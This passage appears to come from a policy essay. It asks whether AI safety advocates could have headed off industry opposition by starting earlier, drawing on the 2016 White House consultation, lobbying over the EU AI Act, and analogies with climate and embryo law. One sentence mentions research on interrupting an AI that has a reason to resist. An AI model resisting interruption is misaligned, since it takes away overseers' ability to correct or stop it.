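The award was a minor event, though. The year before, the foundation had given it to states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, which dismissed the whole idea of the awards as dumb. Other nominees for 2015 included campaigners against killer robots and states that limited automatic license plate readers. The AI alarmists won with 27 percent of an open vote. The foundation was an existing think tank that disliked most restrictions on technology and had added AI warnings to its list. The award led to no new organization or fund.

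The same year, the White House asked the public for advice on AI, and safety researchers responded. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky cofounded, quotes many of the responses. Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to ensure that people can interrupt an AI that has a reason to resist. OpenAI's Ian Goodfellow wanted public funding for similar work, and a respondent from X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, broadly agreed with a list of safety problems that Google researchers had helped to write. None of these requests would have prevented anyone from building AI systems.

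Even so, others dismissed the danger in language much like that of the 2023 arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology center said that fears of rogue AI "fundamentally misunderstand" what AI is. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of researchers, wanted public money for AI safety engineering but warned against curtailing research because of false perceptions of a threat.

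In its October 2016 report, the White House concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy," though it recommended research on them. The administration was not pushing for broad regulation of AI, according to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016). MIRI called the result very promising. It was an easy success for quiet advocacy, since the government endorsed the research and nobody organized to stop it, but it produced no rules.

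The Chamber of Commerce is a useful case because it took part in both periods. In 2016 it sent the government a few dismissive paragraphs. In 2024 it asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. It had considered the extinction scenario mistaken all along, but it started to fight once there was a bill to oppose.

Musk's speech came closer to a demand for regulation. On 15 July 2017, he told the National Governors Association that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for swift government intervention (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, Fortune). He expected some AI companies to "squawk" and threaten to leave the country but doubted that they would go, according to The Nevada Independent. But when Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona asked what governors should do, Musk proposed no bill and said they should start by finding out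 what was happening in the field.

The reactions look similar to the later opposition. Ducey, a Republican who had spent years cutting regulations, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that people who predicted a robot takeover were projecting human urges onto machines. Mark Zuckerberg said in a live broadcast that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible," according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017). LeCun and Zuckerberg therefore opposed such warnings before the 2023 campaign. Neither signed the extinction statement that year, and Meta later funded super PACs.

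Warnings therefore attracted critics within a year or two, as the first argument predicts. But several years of warnings from some of the most famous people in the world produced no organization like Leading the Future. This is fairly good evidence that warnings alone would not have started a counter-mobilization in 2015, and some evidence against the alarm explanation in general. It is much weaker evidence about what an early bill would have done, because nobody wrote one.

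### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. It sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and putting stricter rules on others, such as software that affects people's rights. It did not come out of the debate over extinction risk, and its first version had little to do with the large models that safety advocates worry about.

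Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) found that technology companies had tried to influence the EU's AI Act at every stage, and had fought especially hard when legislators considered including general-purpose AI (systems with many possible uses). PYMNTS reports that Microsoft saw "no need" for a section on such systems in an open letter to the Czech government, which chaired the Council of member states in the second half of 2022. Shortly before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that the law should regulate risky applications rather than the technology. Both the Council and the Parliament postponed the hardest questions.

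Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its account of motives is one-sided, but it worked from internal documents. Those documents are strong evidence that opponents would have acted even before ChatGPT. Companies opposed rules on general-purpose AI in Brussels before the pause letter and before most people had heard of the subject. They used letters and meetings and did not form new organizations, so this was ordinary lobbying, which the proposal and commercial explanations fit about equally well.

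The lobbying grew in 2023. In March, the two members leading the Parliament's work proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and members reported 67 meetings about AI that month, more than in any earlier month that year. By mid-October they had reported 277 meetings, two-thirds of them with companies or trade associations, compared with 56 percent from 2019 to 2022, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The pause letter also dates from March, so the figures alone cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the proposal. But the lobbyists' recorded requests concerned the text of the law. For example, Google and Microsoft wanted to delete a duty to disclose copyrighted training data, and Meta sent governments a 134-page table proposing its own wording for dozens of articles.

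In June, the Parliament settled on a compromise that put duties on foundation models without classifying them all as high-risk. By then, new opponents had appeared. The French company Mistral began in May 2023, two years after the Commission's proposal, and soon raised €105 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, wrote that the Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, opposing the rules.

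On 9 November, French, German and Italian officials reversed their governments' positions and opposed binding rules for foundation models. The Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's account, attributes the sudden reversal to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, which had been founded six months earlier.

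This is the best evidence that an early start can weaken the opposition. If the 2021 proposal had included duties for foundation models, and the EU had passed it within two years, Mistral would not have existed to fight it. But both conditions would have been hard to meet. Few people in Brussels were thinking about such models in 2021, so the proposal mostly did not cover them. The EU also took about three years to pass the act, long enough for an industry to develop during the negotiations.

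Advocates still gained something by starting early. Opponents had to weaken the EU AI Act when it was already in progress, and it passed in 2024 with some testing and transparency duties for the largest models. By contrast, California's legislature took up and passed SB 1047 in a single year, and the bill created no legal requirements because Newsom vetoed it.

After the act passed, the Commission reopened it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame the package largely on technology lobbying, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The package took effect in July 2026 and postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported.

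### Climate change and embryo research

The history of climate policy is a reason not to expect a long period without organized opposition. In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun, and newspapers across the country reported it. The next year, before any treaty limited greenhouse gases, oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition, which spent more than a decade opposing compulsory cuts in emissions.

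Scientists had been warning the White House about carbon dioxide since 1965, but organized opposition came only once politicians took up the subject. Experts' warnings about AI also met little opposition for years, until politicians became involved. An AI campaign in 2015 that reached national politics might have provoked organized opposition too.

However, the fossil fuel industry was already one of the largest in the world in 1989, and limits on emissions threatened its main product. In 2015, no company depended on selling large language models. Google and Microsoft could have afforded any campaign, but a rule on future AI systems would have cost them very little that year. By 2020, they had more to lose, though still far less than in 2023. The climate case is therefore better evidence of how a mature industry responds to advocacy than of how the AI industry would have responded early on.

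Britain's embryo research law is closer to the early start advocates might wish for. The first baby conceived outside the body was born in England in 1978. In 1984, a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended creating an authority to license research on human embryos and banning laboratories from keeping embryos alive for more than 14 days. Parliament enacted both recommendations in 1990. Fertility clinics and research laboratories existed at the time, but no large industry depended on older embryos for its profits.

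The law still met organized opposition, and most of it was not commercial. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban the research entirely, and a bill to do so won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote in 1985 but later ran out of time. Scientists, doctors and patients then founded a campaign group called Progress to defend the research. They organized despite having little money at stake, because a ban would have ended their work or their hope of treatment. This counts against the assumption that a field without rich companies will accept restrictions quietly.

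But the scientists were willing to accept licenses, partly because the alternative was a ban. Something similar might have worked for AI if people who wanted a moratorium had frightened companies into supporting a regulator. The heads of the leading AI companies asked for licensing in 2023. But no legislature was close to passing a moratorium, so they lost little by changing their minds later.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Embryo research reached the agenda only after a famous birth, much as AI did only after ChatGPT, so the case does not show that advocates can get a law before a dramatic event. Legislators could also set a simple limit in days that remained usable for decades. A limit on computing power would become outdated sooner, because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model every year.

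### The same date with different conduct

Advocates could also have begun in 2023, as they did, but exempted open-weight models from the rules they proposed, in line with Ngo's advice. Startup founders and university researchers would have lost their best reason to join the fight over SB 1047, and Mistral, which released its first models with open weights, would have had less to fear in Europe. Google and Microsoft would probably have lobbied anyway, since they objected to the European rules even though they kept their leading models on their own servers. The exemption would have made the opposition smaller and less sympathetic, but the rules would not have covered models whose safeguards anyone can remove, which some advocates consider the most dangerous kind.

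SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill on the same subject, and did better, which is evidence that asking for less works. It succeeded in 2025 even though companies had by then spent more on AI and knew how to fight a bill, so it is also some evidence that advocates' conduct mattered more than when they acted.

An early start can even be a handicap if it commits people to the wrong demand. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, points out that by 2025 a popular movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10^25 operations, would have been asking for something unworkable. Experts can change their proposals when the technology changes, but supporters of a mass movement tend to see a new goal as a betrayal. A threshold chosen in 2015 would have been an even wilder guess.

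Leicht also thinks a mass movement helps its opponents, because they can blame every advocate for its worst moments. He prefers small groups with a particular constituency, such as the youth group Encode, which has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder to dismiss as doomers, but they may win laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. Leicht raises the same problem with policies that satisfy a general wish for AI regulation.

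A pause would have been an especially poor choice for an early campaign. In *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a debate among people who thought AI was dangerous, Alexander says the participants could not agree on when to pause. Some wanted to wait until just before AI became dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models and a six-month pause can be used only once. By that reasoning, a pause in 2015 or 2020 would have achieved almost nothing, even if companies had agreed to it. Alexander also says the organizers could not find anyone to defend the pause letter's actual request, although many participants had signed it. He calls it a compromise that nobody really supported. If he is right, advocates devoted much of the attention they got in 2023 to a demand few of them wanted.

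Holly Elmore, who organized protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, argued in the same debate that advocates should appeal to the public rather than rely on companies and regulators. That was reasonable advice in 2023, when many Americans were already worried about AI. In 2020, she would have had a much smaller audience and a less obvious target.

A regulator is a better early request than a pause because it is still useful if created before the danger arrives. In the pause debate, David Manheim proposed an agency that would approve small systems quickly and watch the most advanced ones closely. A modest version in 2020 could have collected reports from the few companies training very large models and raised its thresholds as computing power got cheaper. Almost no startups would have had to report, and the companies that did would have had little money at risk. The main difficulty would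 have been finding a member of Congress who cared enough to sponsor it. Existing trade groups would probably have lobbied against it, as they did in Brussels, but they would have had a harder time persuading anyone to found a super PAC over it.
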